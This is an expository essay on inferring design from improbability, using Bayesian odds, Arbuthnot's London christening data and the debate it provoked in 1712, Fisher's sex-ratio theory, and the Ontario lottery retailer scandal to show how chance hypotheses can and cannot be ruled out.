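# Ruling out chance and necessity before inferring design, and the limits of the lottery analogy

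## Three rival explanations, and what it takes to rule one out

A design inference argues from the improbability of an event to the conclusion that someone caused it on purpose. Teachers make this inference when two students hand in nearly identical essays, and auditors make it when a lottery employee wins the lottery. Some philosophers and theologians make it about the universe, because life seems to require physical constants within a narrow range. The argument usually has three steps, the first of which is already questionable: the event was too improbable to be chance, no law made it happen, and so an agent must have arranged it.

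A bridge player picks up thirteen cards from a well-shuffled pack. There are 635,013,559,600 possible hands, so the probability of getting exactly that one was about 1 in 635 billion. Nobody concludes that the dealer cheated, because some hand had to come up and each was equally improbable. Likewise, every exact sequence of N tosses of a fair coin has probability 1/2^N. For twenty tosses that is 1 in 1,048,576, whether the sequence is all heads or an irregular mix. In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, the philosopher Elliott Sober uses the example of 1,000 tosses, where each sequence has probability (1/2)^1000, a decimal with 301 zeros after the point. If a probability that small were enough to discredit the hypothesis that the coin is fair, every possible result would discredit it.

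Sober traces the mistake to its resemblance to a valid form of argument, modus tollens, in which "if X then Y" and "not Y" together entail "not X". Adding "probably" makes the argument invalid. If a pack is normal and the draw random, then the card drawn will probably not be the seven of hearts, since the chance of that is 1 in 52. But drawing the seven of hearts is little evidence that the pack isn't normal. True theories often give low probabilities to what is observed, because the probability of a long record shrinks with every entry. Suppose a roulette wheel lands on double zero with probability 1/38, and in 3,800 spins it does so 100 times, the expected number. The probability of that exact sequence of double zeros and other results is (1/38)^100 × (37/38)^3700, which is less than 1 in 10^200.

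Whether an improbable event lowers the probability of the hypothesis that made it improbable depends on the rival hypotheses. Sober illustrates this with an example from the statistician Richard Royall. One urn contains 2% white balls and another contains 0.0001%. A servant brings one of them, and the first ball drawn from it is white. A white ball was improbable if this is the 2% urn, but it was 20,000 times less probable if this is the other one, so the draw is strong evidence for the 2% urn.

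### Chance, necessity and design

A chance hypothesis attributes the outcome to a random process with stated probabilities, which need not be equal. A necessity hypothesis holds that a law or a standing condition made the outcome certain or nearly so. William Dembski, who published a procedure for detecting design in 1998, calls this "regularity". A design hypothesis holds that an agent brought the outcome about on purpose. If a die shows six, someone may have thrown a fair die, thrown a die with six spots on every face, or placed the die by hand with the six on top.

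It is less clear that the three exclude one another. In *How Not to Detect Design*, a review of Dembski's book, Fitelson, Stephens and Sober consider an official who has to decide which of two parties comes first on a ballot. The official might spin a roulette wheel on which double zero stands for one party and every other number for the other, toss a fair coin, or favour one party. Dembski classes these as regularity, chance and design respectively, but in all three an agent acts on purpose. The definitions above avoid most of this overlap because they apply to the outcome rather than the procedure, and an official who tosses a coin intends the toss but does not intend heads.

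The wheel favours one party with probability 37/38, and still no fact settles whether this is a chance hypothesis with unequal probabilities or a case of near-necessity. Appealing to laws does not settle it either, because a law can be probabilistic. The law of radioactive decay gives the probability that an atom will decay within the hour, but does not determine whether it will. Chance hypotheses and necessity lie on the same scale, with necessity at the end where an outcome has probability 1.

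Design can also work through chance and necessity. Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, points out that a printing press is as mindless as the newspaper it produces, but further back in the causal chain is a person who set the type. Similarly, if a gambler weights a die, the weight explains the run of sixes and the gambler explains the weight. Showing that a physical condition produced an outcome therefore does not show that nobody intended it. Explanations can also be mixed, as when a player cheats on some throws and leaves the rest to luck. Chance, necessity and design exclude one another only as explanations of what settled a particular outcome at a particular point in the causal chain.

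Dembski makes the three explanations cover every possibility by defining design as whatever remains once regularity and chance are ruled out. Under that definition, design does not entail a designer, and Dembski allows that it need not involve intelligent agency. If design instead means the purposeful act of an agent, the conclusion is more interesting, but the three explanations are no longer exhaustive by definition. An argument equivocates if it uses the first meaning to show that only design is left and the second to conclude that an agent was responsible.

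The claim that an event happened by chance implies no probability for it until someone specifies the process. That a coin is fair and that it lands heads seven times in ten are both chance hypotheses, but they give the same tosses different probabilities. Fitelson and colleagues argue that a person may test and reject every specific law they think of without having to conclude that no law explains the event.

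### Inference to the best explanation and eliminative inference

Two patterns of argument are used to choose one explanation from a list of rivals. The first descends from what the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) named abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* sets out his schema: someone observes a surprising fact, the fact would be a matter of course if A were true, and so there is reason to suspect that A is true. For Peirce, abduction only supplied hypotheses, which scientists would then test.

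In a 1965 paper, Gilbert Harman made the pattern into a way of accepting hypotheses and called it inference to the best explanation. In the passage that The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* reproduces, Harman infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other, and adds that one must first be able to reject the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011, revised 2025) gives an example that is itself a design inference. A walker on a beach sees what looks like a portrait of Winston Churchill in the sand. An ant's trail could have taken that shape by accident, but a person drawing with a stick is a much better explanation, so the walker concludes that a person drew it.

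Explanations are usually judged by their simplicity, generality and fit with established theories, none of which philosophers understand very well. Inference to the best explanation can also lead us to accept a poor explanation when the alternatives are worse. Peter Lipton, who wrote the standard book on the subject, therefore required that the best explanation also be good enough, but nobody has yet supplied a criterion for "good enough".

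Eliminative inference has a different form: A or B or C; not A; not B; so C. This is deductively valid, so the conclusion can be false only if a premise is false. The first premise is false if the true explanation is missing from the list, and the other two are seldom certain. Doubts about those two add up, so if A and B each keep a probability of 5%, C can have at most 90%, even if the list is complete.

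The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), revised in 2025, traces eliminativism back to Francis Bacon and John Stuart Mill and finds it most credible where people can run experiments. Blinding in a medical trial, for example, removes rival explanations of a patient's recovery before the result comes in. A single past event allows no such control. Elimination also lets people accept C without asking how probable C makes the evidence, which matters a great deal for design. The walker on the beach considered what a person with a stick would be likely to draw, but someone arguing only by elimination would not need to.

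### Three senses of "ruled out"

The premise "not A" can rest on three quite different grounds.

A hypothesis can be ruled out by contradiction when it entails that something will not happen, and it happens. One tail refutes the claim that a coin has heads on both sides. This method doesn't require a rival hypothesis, and hypotheses of necessity are the most open to it. But the observation often contradicts only a set of assumptions taken together, without showing which one is false. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was off the path that Newton's theory predicted for a solar system of seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and observers soon found Neptune. Chance hypotheses can't be ruled out by contradiction because, as Sober notes, the claim that a coin is fair is logically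 consistent with every finite run of tosses.

Sometimes a hypothesis allows the evidence but gives it a very low probability. Karl Popper, who wanted scientific theories to be falsifiable, proposed treating a probabilistic theory as false when something happens that the theory makes improbable enough, and conceded that the cut-off is a matter of convention. The statistician Ronald Fisher reasoned that either the theory is false or something very improbable has occurred. That is true, but it gives no reason to believe one rather than the other.

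Suppose ten coin tosses give seven tails and three heads in a particular order. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that sequence. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has a chance of about 1 in 13,300, so the tosses favour the fair coin over this one by about 13 to 1. A coin that lands tails 70% of the time has a chance of about 1 in 450, so the tosses favour it over the fair coin by a little over 2 to 1. The fair coin's probability is the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes from the rival coin.

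We can rule out a hypothesis when a rival is far more probable, given all the evidence and how plausible each was at the start. This is the only one of the three senses in which evidence can properly rule out a chance hypothesis, and it requires some arithmetic.

### Bayes's theorem in odds form

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the evidence, written P(E | H). It is easy to confuse with P(H | E), the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, which is the posterior probability. The prior probability, P(H), is how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence came in. For two rival hypotheses, Bayes's theorem connects them like this:

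P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = (P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)) × (P(H₁) / P(H₂))

In words, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The likelihood ratio carries everything the evidence contributes.

Suppose a box holds 100 dice. Ninety-nine are fair, and one is loaded so that it shows six half the time and each other face one time in ten. Someone draws a die at random and throws it repeatedly. The prior odds that it is the loaded one are 1 to 99. Each six multiplies those odds by 3, because a six has probability 1/2 on the loaded die and 1/6 on a fair one.

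| Sixes in a row | Likelihood ratio, loaded to fair | Posterior odds | Probability that the die is loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 27 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 5 | 243 | 243 to 99 | 71% |
| 10 | 59,049 | about 596 to 1 | 99.8% |

The first row shows that evidence can support a claim without making it probably true, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on confirmation discusses at length. One six nearly triples the probability that the die is loaded, but the die is still almost certainly fair. The third row shows the problem with rejecting chance whenever a result's probability falls below a cut-off. A fair die produces five sixes in a row only once in 7,776 attempts, which is below almost any threshold in common use, but there is still a 29% probability that the die is fair.

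Now suppose we replace one of the fair dice with a trick die that has a six on every face. After five sixes, the trick die has a probability of about 96%, the loaded die 3%, and the fair dice together a little over 1%. If the sixth throw is a four, the trick die is ruled out, because it has no four. The loaded die rises to 60% and the fair dice to 40%, so it would have been a mistake to rule out the fair dice after the fifth throw.

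The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives a bound on how much evidence is enough to rule out a rival in this third sense. If H₁ was at first no more than K times as probable as H₂, and the evidence is less than ε/K times as probable on H₁ as on H₂, then the posterior probability of H₁ is below ε. For example, if H₁ began up to a thousand times as probable as H₂, evidence that is 100,000 times as probable on H₂ as on H₁ pushes H₁ below 1%.

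If a cheat and a careless factory would have given the loaded die the same bias, throwing it cannot show which was responsible. Every sequence of throws has the same probability under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however many throws are made. Telling them apart requires other information, such as who owned the die and who was betting.

The theorem also explains why a bridge hand is not evidence of cheating when we have no idea which hand a cheat would want. The hypothesis that the dealer meant to deal exactly this hand has a likelihood of 1, against 1 in 635 billion for an honest shuffle, but its prior probability is correspondingly small. Let c be the prior probability that the dealer cheats, and N the number of possible hands. Spreading c evenly over all the hands gives the hypothesis a prior of c/N. The posterior odds of cheating are then (c/N × 1) / ((1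 − c) × 1/N). The Ns cancel, leaving c/(1 − c), the same as the odds before the deal.

Thirteen spades are another matter, because a cheat might well want them. If a cheating dealer would choose that hand one time in a hundred, and only one dealer in a million cheats, the odds after the deal are still about 6,350 to 1 for cheating over an honest shuffle. The hand is as probable as any other under chance, but more probable than an ordinary hand under design.

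### Explanationists and Bayesians

The figure of one in a hundred came from a judgement about what a cheat would be after, and philosophers disagree about how much weight such judgements deserve. Bayesian confirmation theory does not mention explanation, and its more permissive versions accept any priors that obey the probability axioms. Explanationists hold that a hypothesis gains credibility by explaining the evidence well. Bas van Fraassen argued that a rule giving good explanations extra probability is redundant if it agrees with Bayes's theorem, and that if it departs from the theorem, a bookmaker can offer its user a set of apparently fair bets that together guarantee a loss. Defenders reply that such a rule may have compensating advantages, and Igor Douven and others have found conditions under which these rules give the true hypothesis a high probability sooner than Bayes's theorem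 does.

Lipton proposed a compromise in which Bayesians use explanatory considerations to set their priors and likelihoods where nothing else fixes them. That is roughly what happened with the thirteen spades. Jonathan Weisberg made a related suggestion, that explanatory considerations favour some ways of dividing up the possibilities over others. Spreading probability evenly over the 635 billion hands a cheat might intend gives an enormously different answer from spreading it over two options, a perfect suit and anything else. Weisberg admits that the proposal does not yet go very far. How much weight each division should get remains unclear, and in a design inference that choice can matter more than the improbability that prompted the inference.

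## London births, 1629 to 1710: the first calculation against chance

John Arbuthnot, physician to Queen Anne, thought arithmetic could show that God looks after the human race. In *An Argument for Divine Providence*, he listed the numbers of boys and girls christened in London in each year from 1629 to 1710. Boys outnumbered girls in all 82 years, but never by a large margin. The counts were 5,218 to 4,683 in 1629 and 7,765 to 7,683 in 1703.

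Arbuthnot treated each birth as the throw of a two-sided die with faces M and F. Expanding (M + F)ⁿ gives the number of ways n dice can produce each mixture of faces. Ten dice give exactly five of each in 252 cases out of 1,024, and the proportion shrinks as the number of dice grows, so an exact tie among a city's births is very unlikely. He then imagined A betting B that more boys than girls would be born every year. If the faces are equally likely, A's chance in any one year is slightly under 1/2, because of the possible tie. Arbuthnot rounded it up to 1/2, which favours the chance hypothesis. A's chance of winning in all 82 years is then (1/2)^82, or about 1 in 4.8 × 10²⁴.

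He added, without a calculation, that the excess of boys also stayed within narrow limits, probably all over the world and for "Ages of Ages". On that assumption A's chance was smaller than any fraction one could name, and Arbuthnot concluded that "it is Art, not Chance, that governs". He also gave a reason for a designer to want more boys. Men "must seek their Food with danger" and die in greater numbers, so a surplus of boys at birth leaves roughly one man for each woman at the age of marriage.

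Arbuthnot was arguing against Epicureans, who held that particles moving at random in the void eventually form stable and orderly combinations. Sober sets the paper against this background in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, which helps explain why the word "chance" has two meanings in it. In the calculation it means that boys and girls are equally probable, while in the conclusion it means that nobody planned the world. The number 4.8 × 10²⁴ bears only on the first meaning.

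### Bernoulli's loaded die

Nicholas Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, heard the argument while travelling in Holland and England in 1712, and objected first to the claim about narrow limits. When someone tosses a great many coins, close to half will nearly always land heads. He wrote that it would be a miracle if the numbers of boys and girls did not stay close together.

Nicholas Bernoulli then dropped the assumption that boys and girls are equally probable and used Arbuthnot's own table to estimate the ratio as 7,237 boys to 6,763 girls in every 14,000 births. On the same scale, the table's extremes were 7,507 boys in 1661 and 7,037 in 1703. *Correspondence of N. Bernoulli with W. 's Gravesande Regarding Divine Providence* contains his proof that the odds are at least 303 to 1 that the boys in any one year will fall within 200 of 7,237. The probability that this happens a hundred years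 running is at least 72%. In *Correspondence of Nicholas Bernoulli and Montmort on Divine Providence*, he described the same idea to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort with a rounder ratio, 18 to 17, and represented each year's births as 14,000 dice, each with 18 white faces and 17 black.

The same die accounts for boys outnumbering girls in all 82 years. With 14,000 births a year and a probability of 18/35 for a boy, girls would equal or outnumber boys about once in 2,700 years, so the probability of boys outnumbering girls for 82 years in a row is about 97%. London had fewer christenings than that in most years, and the proportion of boys varies more when the total is smaller, but with the recorded totals the probability is still above three in four.

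Arbuthnot should have considered unequal dice. According to the biographical page *John Arbuthonot*, he almost certainly wrote *Of the Laws of Chance* (1692). That book ends with a remark that its problems all assume equally probable outcomes and that other assumptions would give quite different cases. It then leaves the reader a puzzle about a die shaped like a brick, with sides of different lengths.

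### What the christening registers recorded

Bernoulli's die did not quite fit the table either. He told Montmort that the odds were at least 43 to 1 that the number of boys in a given year would fall within 163 of 7,200. He then counted eleven years with more boys than the upper limit, and calculated odds of more than 226 to 1 against so many. This served his purpose, because it showed that the yearly figures were not suspiciously close together, but it was also evidence against a die with one fixed ratio. Part of the excess comes from assuming 14,000 births every year, when the register for 1650 has only 5,612.

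The statistician Francis Anscombe concluded in 1981 that the figures vary too much to fit any fixed probability of a boy, and suspected that the registers gave a biased picture of the births. Campbell, in *Arbuthnot and the Human Sex Ratio*, found that the variance of the yearly proportion of boys was about twice what chance would produce with 10,000 births a year. Leaving out the two decades up to 1660, when religious and political upheaval may have kept parents from having their children christened, reduced the excess without removing it. Campbell conjectures that epidemics explain much of what remains. The historian of statistics Anders Hald pointed instead to politics, since christenings fell from around 10,000 a year before 1642 to about 6,000 in the 1650s, and the most lopsided years, 1659 to 1661, came around the Restoration of the monarchy. Sober remarks that the data do seem to show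 the influence of intelligent design by humans.

HistData's *Arbuthnot*, the documentation for a modern copy of the table, reports Sandy Zabell's finding that the entries for 1674 and 1704 are identical, which looks like a copying error. It also notes that the registers count baptisms rather than births. Boys die in infancy more often than girls, so delays in baptism should have pushed the recorded ratio below the usual 105 boys to 100 girls at birth. London's was about 107 to 100, possibly because the registers missed more girls than boys.

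None of this makes the hypothesis of equal probabilities tenable, since boys outnumber girls at birth in modern records too. But it does weaken Arbuthnot's claim that the excess of boys kept an almost constant proportion, the part of his argument he did not support with a calculation.

### A law that needs an author

Willem 's Gravesande, a Dutch natural philosopher, accepted Bernoulli's mathematics but denied that it undermined Arbuthnot's argument. If chance ran the world, he wrote, a boy and a girl would be equally probable at every birth, because chance is not "discerning enough" to favour the sex the human race needs more of. In his view, God could have produced the London figures by intervening in each birth or by establishing a law at the beginning that made boys more probable. Bernoulli had shown that the figures follow naturally once such a law is in place. To refute Arbuthnot, Bernoulli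 would have to show that chance could have given boys the higher probability and then preserved it.

In *Démonstration Mathématique du soin que Dieu prend*, 's Gravesande did the calculation that Arbuthnot had skipped, the probability that the number of boys would stay between the table's extremes every year. He scaled each year to the average of 11,429 births, which made the extremes 5,745 and 6,128 boys. If boys and girls are equally likely, the odds against landing between those limits are about 2.4 to 1 in a single year and a 44-digit number to 1 over 82 years. He compared that number with the grains in a globe made entirely of sand. However, he had taken the limits from the table after seeing it. Any table has a highest and a lowest year, and over a long enough run the probability of staying between them will nearly always look tiny.

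Bernoulli replied on 30 December 1712 that he agreed with everything 's Gravesande had said. If boys and girls were equally likely, a male majority in so many successive years would be very improbable. He concluded that a newborn in London is more likely to be a boy, and said he had "never denied" that this was an effect of Providence. He still rejected Arbuthnot's claim that chance would not keep the numbers so close together. To show that the ratio need not be the same everywhere, he mentioned places in Switzerland where girls were said to outnumber boys. The editor of 's Gravesande's works replied that many Swiss boys left to serve as soldiers abroad.

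Abraham de Moivre, a French mathematician living in London, defended Arbuthnot more firmly. Sober quotes his reply from the 1756 edition of *The Doctrine of Chances*. De Moivre accepts that Bernoulli can infer the ratio from the observations, but says that the ratio itself, "the Form of the Die", is the work of intelligence. He argues that if someone showed us a number of dice, each with 18 white faces and 17 black, we would not doubt that a craftsman had made them for a purpose.

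De Moivre's own mathematics had already shown that steady proportions prove little. In *On the Law of Normal Probability*, he calculated that in 3,600 tosses of a fair two-coloured disc, the odds are better than 2 to 1 that white will come up between 1,770 and 1,830 times. As the number of tosses grows, the typical deviation shrinks as a share of the total. He wrote that chance "very little disturbs" events that follow a fixed law. A chance process with fixed probabilities would therefore produce the steadiness of the London figures, which leaves a designer to explain only why the probabilities have the values they do.

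In *The Doctrine of Chances*, De Moivre also sets chance and design "in Competition" in an example about cards. Someone opens two new packs of piquet cards and finds all 32 cards in the same order in both. De Moivre puts the odds that the maker arranged them at more than 2.6 × 10³⁵ to 1. But that figure measures how improbable the match would be if both packs had been thoroughly shuffled. It is strong evidence of design only because card makers exist and have good reason to pack their cards in a standard order. De Moivre had no comparable facts about makers of reproductive systems.

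Sober analyzes the exchange using biology's distinction between proximate explanations, which give the mechanism at work, and ultimate explanations, which say how that mechanism came to exist. Arbuthnot compared a proximate explanation (each birth is a fair toss) with an ultimate one (God wanted enough husbands). Rejecting the fair toss doesn't show who or what set up the mechanism that replaces it. In the compromise that Bernoulli and 's Gravesande reached and de Moivre accepted, the proximate explanation of the christenings is a die weighted 18 to 17 toward boys, and the ultimate explanation is that God set the weighting.

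In that compromise, the christenings serve only to establish the ratio. The rest of the argument would apply equally to any useful law, and one can again demand an author for whatever explains the law. Whether that demand is reasonable depends on whether anything besides an author could have produced a useful ratio, and in 1712 nobody had another explanation to offer.

### Two ways to read the argument

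Sober finds two possible readings of Arbuthnot's argument. One is the invalid argument from improbability alone, which Sober calls probabilistic modus tollens. The other compares likelihoods. The data are very improbable under equal probabilities and probable under design, so they favour design. This argument is valid if one adds what Ian Hacking called the Law of Likelihood, that data favour whichever of two hypotheses gives them the higher probability. Sober is inclined towards the second reading because Arbuthnot spent some effort on what a benevolent God would do about male mortality, which has no place in probabilistic modus tollens.

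The London table shows why the first form fails. If Bernoulli's die is exactly right, even the most probable number of boys in 14,000 births, 7,200, has a probability of only about 1 in 148. Over 82 years, such probabilities multiply to less than 1 in 10¹⁷⁰ for the exact record in the table. This is far smaller than the number that was supposed to refute equal probabilities. A rule that rejects any hypothesis that makes the data this improbable would therefore reject Bernoulli's die and any other die put in its place. Sober notes that the rule can reject every member of an exhaustive list, even though one must be true.

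Fisher's disjunction, that either the hypothesis is false or something very improbable has happened, does not help, because it includes no rival hypothesis to compare it with. His significance tests reject a hypothesis when it makes the data improbable enough. Their defenders may suggest describing the data more coarsely, as "boys led in 82 years" rather than as 82 exact pairs of numbers. The coarse description does separate the two dice, but Sober objects that nothing in the theory of significance testing explains why it captures all the relevant evidence. Comparing likelihoods can explain why, since details that are equally probable on both hypotheses cancel out.

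Comparing likelihoods also shows how strongly the table supports design. Suppose, generously, that design made 82 male majorities certain. The table then favours design over equal probabilities by 4.8 × 10²⁴ to 1. But Bernoulli's die gives those majorities a probability of more than three in four, so the table favours design over the die by at most about 1.3 to 1, which is hardly evidence at all. Ruling out equal probabilities leaves a chance hypothesis for every other ratio of boys to girls, and several of these fit the record almost as well as design could.

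Sober asks how Arbuthnot knew that God wanted equal numbers of men and women at the age of marriage, and why a God who wanted this would add boys at birth rather than let fewer men die. One can invent an answer, but no independent evidence supports it.

### The explanation nobody had listed

Charles Darwin proposed an alternative in the first edition of *The Descent of Man* (1871). If a species produces too many males, those without mates leave no young. Pairs that happen to produce fewer males and more females will have more descendants, who inherit the tendency, and the excess shrinks. The argument assumes monogamy, but Darwin knew that many mammals, and probably early humans, were not monogamous. In the second edition he withdrew it without saying what had changed his mind, calling the problem so intricate that it was safer to leave it to the future.

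In 1884 Carl Düsing removed the assumption by counting grandchildren. If a generation has m males and f females that produce N offspring, the average male has N/m offspring and the average female N/f. With 80 males, 100 females and 400 offspring, that is 5 for each male and 4 for each female. A son therefore gives a parent in the previous generation more grandchildren on average than a daughter does, however unevenly the matings are shared out. The advantage disappears when there are equal numbers of males and females.

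Fisher, the same Fisher who gave us the disjunction, added the cost of raising children in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). In Sober's reconstruction, a mother has resources T and spends a fraction p of them on sons. An average son costs c_m and brings a benefit of b_m in grandchildren, and an average daughter costs c_f and brings b_f. The mother's total is

b_m × pT/c_m + b_f × (1 − p)T/c_f

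A mother who spends a fraction p* on sons, when the rest spend p, does better than they do exactly when (b_m/c_m − b_f/c_f)(p* − p) > 0. If sons return more grandchildren per unit of cost, mothers who spend more on sons leave more descendants. If daughters return more, mothers who spend more on daughters do. Selection stops favoring either sex when the two returns are equal. Substituting N/m and N/f for the benefits b_m and b_f gives m × c_m = f × c_f. The population then spends the same total on each sex, and the ratio of males to females is c_f/c_m.

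This can account for a surplus of boys at birth. A child who dies young has used fewer of its parents' resources than one they raise to independence. If boys die more often while they still depend on their parents, the average boy born uses fewer resources than the average girl, so devoting equal resources to each sex means more boys. A ratio of 18 to 17 would require the average boy to use about 5.6% less. Nobody measured those resources in Stuart London, so the theory explains the direction of the bias better than its exact size. But it uses the greater mortality of males, which Arbuthnot had stressed, and it meets the challenge that 's Gravesande had set Bernoulli, because unplanned variation can favour boys and selection can preserve the preference.

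The theory also predicts when the sex ratio should be very different. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton considered wasps whose young hatch inside a host and mate with one another before the females fly off. Suppose a single mother lays ten eggs in a host, and each of her daughters will lay ten in turn. Five sons and five daughters give her 50 grandchildren, while one son and nine daughters give her 90. Biologists find heavily female broods in many such insects. A designer who wants a husband for every wife would have no reason to make such broods. If the designer's aims can change from species to species, the hypothesis of a benevolent designer predicts no particular ratio.

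### The best of a bad lot

Those who debated the London births in 1712 did not consider the explanation that biologists now accept. In *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen (1989) turned this possibility into a general objection to inference to the best explanation. The inference selects the best hypothesis that people have thought of, which may be "the best of a bad lot". To believe that hypothesis, one must also believe that the truth is probably among those considered, and comparing them cannot show that. He also argued that, for any body of evidence, many hypotheses nobody has formulated would explain it at least as well, and most of them must be false because they contradict one another. If all we know about our favoured hypothesis is that it is one of the hypotheses that explain the evidence this well, we should think it probably false.

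Stathis Psillos replied in 1996 that we usually know more than that, because scientists use background knowledge to draw up their lists of explanations, and this rules out most candidates before any comparison starts. The reply depends on that background knowledge being sound. Arbuthnot supposed that the first parents' seed already contained the two sexes in equal numbers, and with that belief he would not have listed natural selection.

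Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, argued that van Fraassen's position undermines itself. Van Fraassen allows that scientists reliably rank the hypotheses they consider. But ranking depends on background theories, so reliable ranking requires those theories to be mostly true, and scientists accepted them in the same way, as the best available. The truth must therefore often have been among the hypotheses they considered. This seems right for a mature science, but not for every case. Bernoulli correctly ranked the 18-to-17 die above the fair one using little besides the binomial expansion, but that ranking did not help him explain where the ratio came from.

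Lipton also pointed out that one can always make a list of hypotheses complete by setting a hypothesis against its denial. For example, either an agent fixed the ratio of the sexes or none did. But the denial does not specify what happened instead, so it gives the London figures no definite probability. A Bayesian can set aside some prior probability for explanations nobody has thought of, but still has to guess how probable they make the evidence.

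How much to set aside for explanations no one has thought of depends partly on how often scientists have missed them in the past. P. Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues from nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's, that capable scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. On this view, the omission of natural selection in 1712 was typical of the search for deep causes, and being unable to think of a rival explanation is weak evidence that none exists.

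In *Inference to the Only Explanation* (2007), Alexander Bird argues that evidence can sometimes refute every candidate explanation except one, and that we can then know the remaining one is true. The inference needs three premises: the fact has an explanation, the explanation is one of the candidates, and the evidence refutes all the others. Bird's favoured example is the Vienna physician Ignaz Semmelweis, who in the 1840s investigated why childbed fever killed far more women in the ward staffed by medical students than in the midwives' ward. Semmelweis could rule out bad air because both wards shared it, and crowding because the midwives' ward was more crowded. That left matter from corpses on the students' hands, and deaths fell sharply when the students washed their hands in chlorinated lime. This explanation still needed correcting later, because nobody had listed bacteria as a candidate.

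Arbuthnot's argument does not meet one of Bird's premises, even with Bernoulli's correction added. The steady majority of boys did have an explanation, and the evidence did refute the hypothesis that boys and girls were equally likely. But the true explanation was not among the candidates. More christening records could not have revealed this, because every hypothesis that gives boys a probability of 18/35 makes the same predictions about the registers.

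## Lottery wins that were rigged and lottery wins that were luck

People can sometimes check whether a suspicious lottery win was rigged, whereas nobody can now find out what caused the surplus of boys in the London registers. Shopkeepers have confessed to stealing tickets, and investigators have run an old number generator to see what it would produce. Such cases make it possible to compare what the probabilities suggested with what turned out to be true.

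### A stranger and an insider

Suppose a lottery sells ten million tickets and draws one, and somebody rigs one draw in 10,000. The prior odds that a given draw is rigged are then 1 to 9,999.

Suppose the winner is a woman with no tie to the organisers. Her chance of winning a fair draw was 1 in ten million. We would assign her the same chance if the draw was rigged, because we have no idea whom it would favour. As with the ordinary bridge hand, the likelihood ratio is 1, so her win does not change the odds that the draw was rigged.

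Now suppose the winner runs the drawing machine, and we judge that half of all riggings would be for his benefit. Rigging gives his win a probability of 1/2, a fair draw still gives it 1 in ten million, and the ratio is 5 million. The posterior odds are

5,000,000 × 1/9,999 ≈ 500 to 1

or a probability of about 99.8%. The judgement about the insider also affects the stranger. If half of all riggings favour him, only half are left for everyone else, and a stranger's win makes rigging slightly less probable than it was before the draw.

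The figure of 500 to 1 is fragile, as two small changes show.

| Winner | Probability if fair | Probability if rigged | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds of rigging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger, beneficiary unknown | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 | 1 to 9,999 |
| An insider whom half of all riggings would favour | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 | 5,000,000 | about 500 to 1 |
| The same insider, holding 100 tickets | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 50,000 | about 5 to 1 |
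| One of 1,000 insiders who share that half equally | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 | about 1 to 2 |

Real lotteries have a great many insiders, and some of them buy a lot of tickets.

### The Ontario ticket sellers

Lottery players in Ontario often handed their tickets to a shop clerk to find out whether they had won. In 2001 a clerk in Coboconk gave Bob Edmonds the free ticket he had won on one of his tickets, but did not tell him that another had won $250,000. She claimed that prize herself. It took him more than three years to get a settlement. In 2006 producers at the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) began to wonder how many other clerks had done the same. Between 1999 and 2006 the province had paid 5,713 prizes of $50,000 or more, and people who worked in shops that sold tickets had collected about 200 of them.

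Ticket sellers also play, so they should win some prizes honestly. Rosenthal (2013), in *Statistics and the Ontario Lottery Retailer Scandal*, explains how he worked out how many for the CBC. He assumed that sellers would win in proportion to the money they spent. An official of the Ontario Lottery and Gaming Corporation had testified that there were 50,000 or 60,000 sellers, a survey suggested that they spent up to 1.5 times as much as the average adult, and Ontario had about 8.9 million adults. The expected number of wins is

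5,713 × (60,000 × 1.5) / 8,900,000 ≈ 58

which Rosenthal gives as 57. He then used the Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event happens when it has very many chances to happen. With 57 wins expected, the probability of 200 or more is less than 1 in 10⁴⁸. The figure was soon in the newspapers and the provincial legislature. As Rosenthal notes, some of the reports forgot that it assumes the 57 is correct.

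The corporation disputed that assumption. Its own survey found that sellers spent 1.9 times as much as other people, and days before the broadcast it told the CBC that there were 140,000 sellers. However, 39,000 of these turned out to have left their jobs. At the higher spending rate, the remaining 101,000 would be expected to win about 123 prizes, and the chance of 200 or more is still below 1 in 7 billion. With all 140,000, the expected number is 171, and the chance of 200 or more is about 1 in 60. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of sellers, which nobody had counted.

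André Marin, the provincial ombudsman, investigated, and *A Game of Trust* (Marin, 2007) describes the opinions the corporation had collected from outside experts. One expert suggested that sellers might know which games had the best chances and play those more often, so the excess could be normal variation. Nicholas Bernoulli answered Arbuthnot in the same way when he replaced the fair die with a loaded one. The ombudsman's own expert agreed that the data were unreliable, but thought a lottery could use this kind of analysis to tell when it needed to act against fraud.

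Theft also predicts where the extra wins should be, which better-informed gambling doesn't obviously do. Independent convenience stores had about a fifth of Ontario's sellers, but convenience stores accounted for 101 of 190 identified insider wins. Rosenthal did a similar analysis in Nova Scotia and found that store owners had won 22 of 448 major prizes when he expected just over one. Of the 22, 18 ran independent convenience stores. No plausible correction to the headcount would explain so large a difference. In British Columbia, the number of retailer wins fell after officials began to scrutinise them, but scrutiny would have given sellers no reason to stop winning if they were simply good at choosing games.

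None of this identified a thief. If 57 of the 200 wins were honest, about seven in ten were dishonest, and if the corporation's higher estimate of 123 honest wins was right, about four in ten were. Neither proportion would justify taking a prize from a particular person, so investigators needed facts about the ticket. The corporation's computers recorded where and when each ticket in its draw games was sold, and real owners could usually describe how they played.

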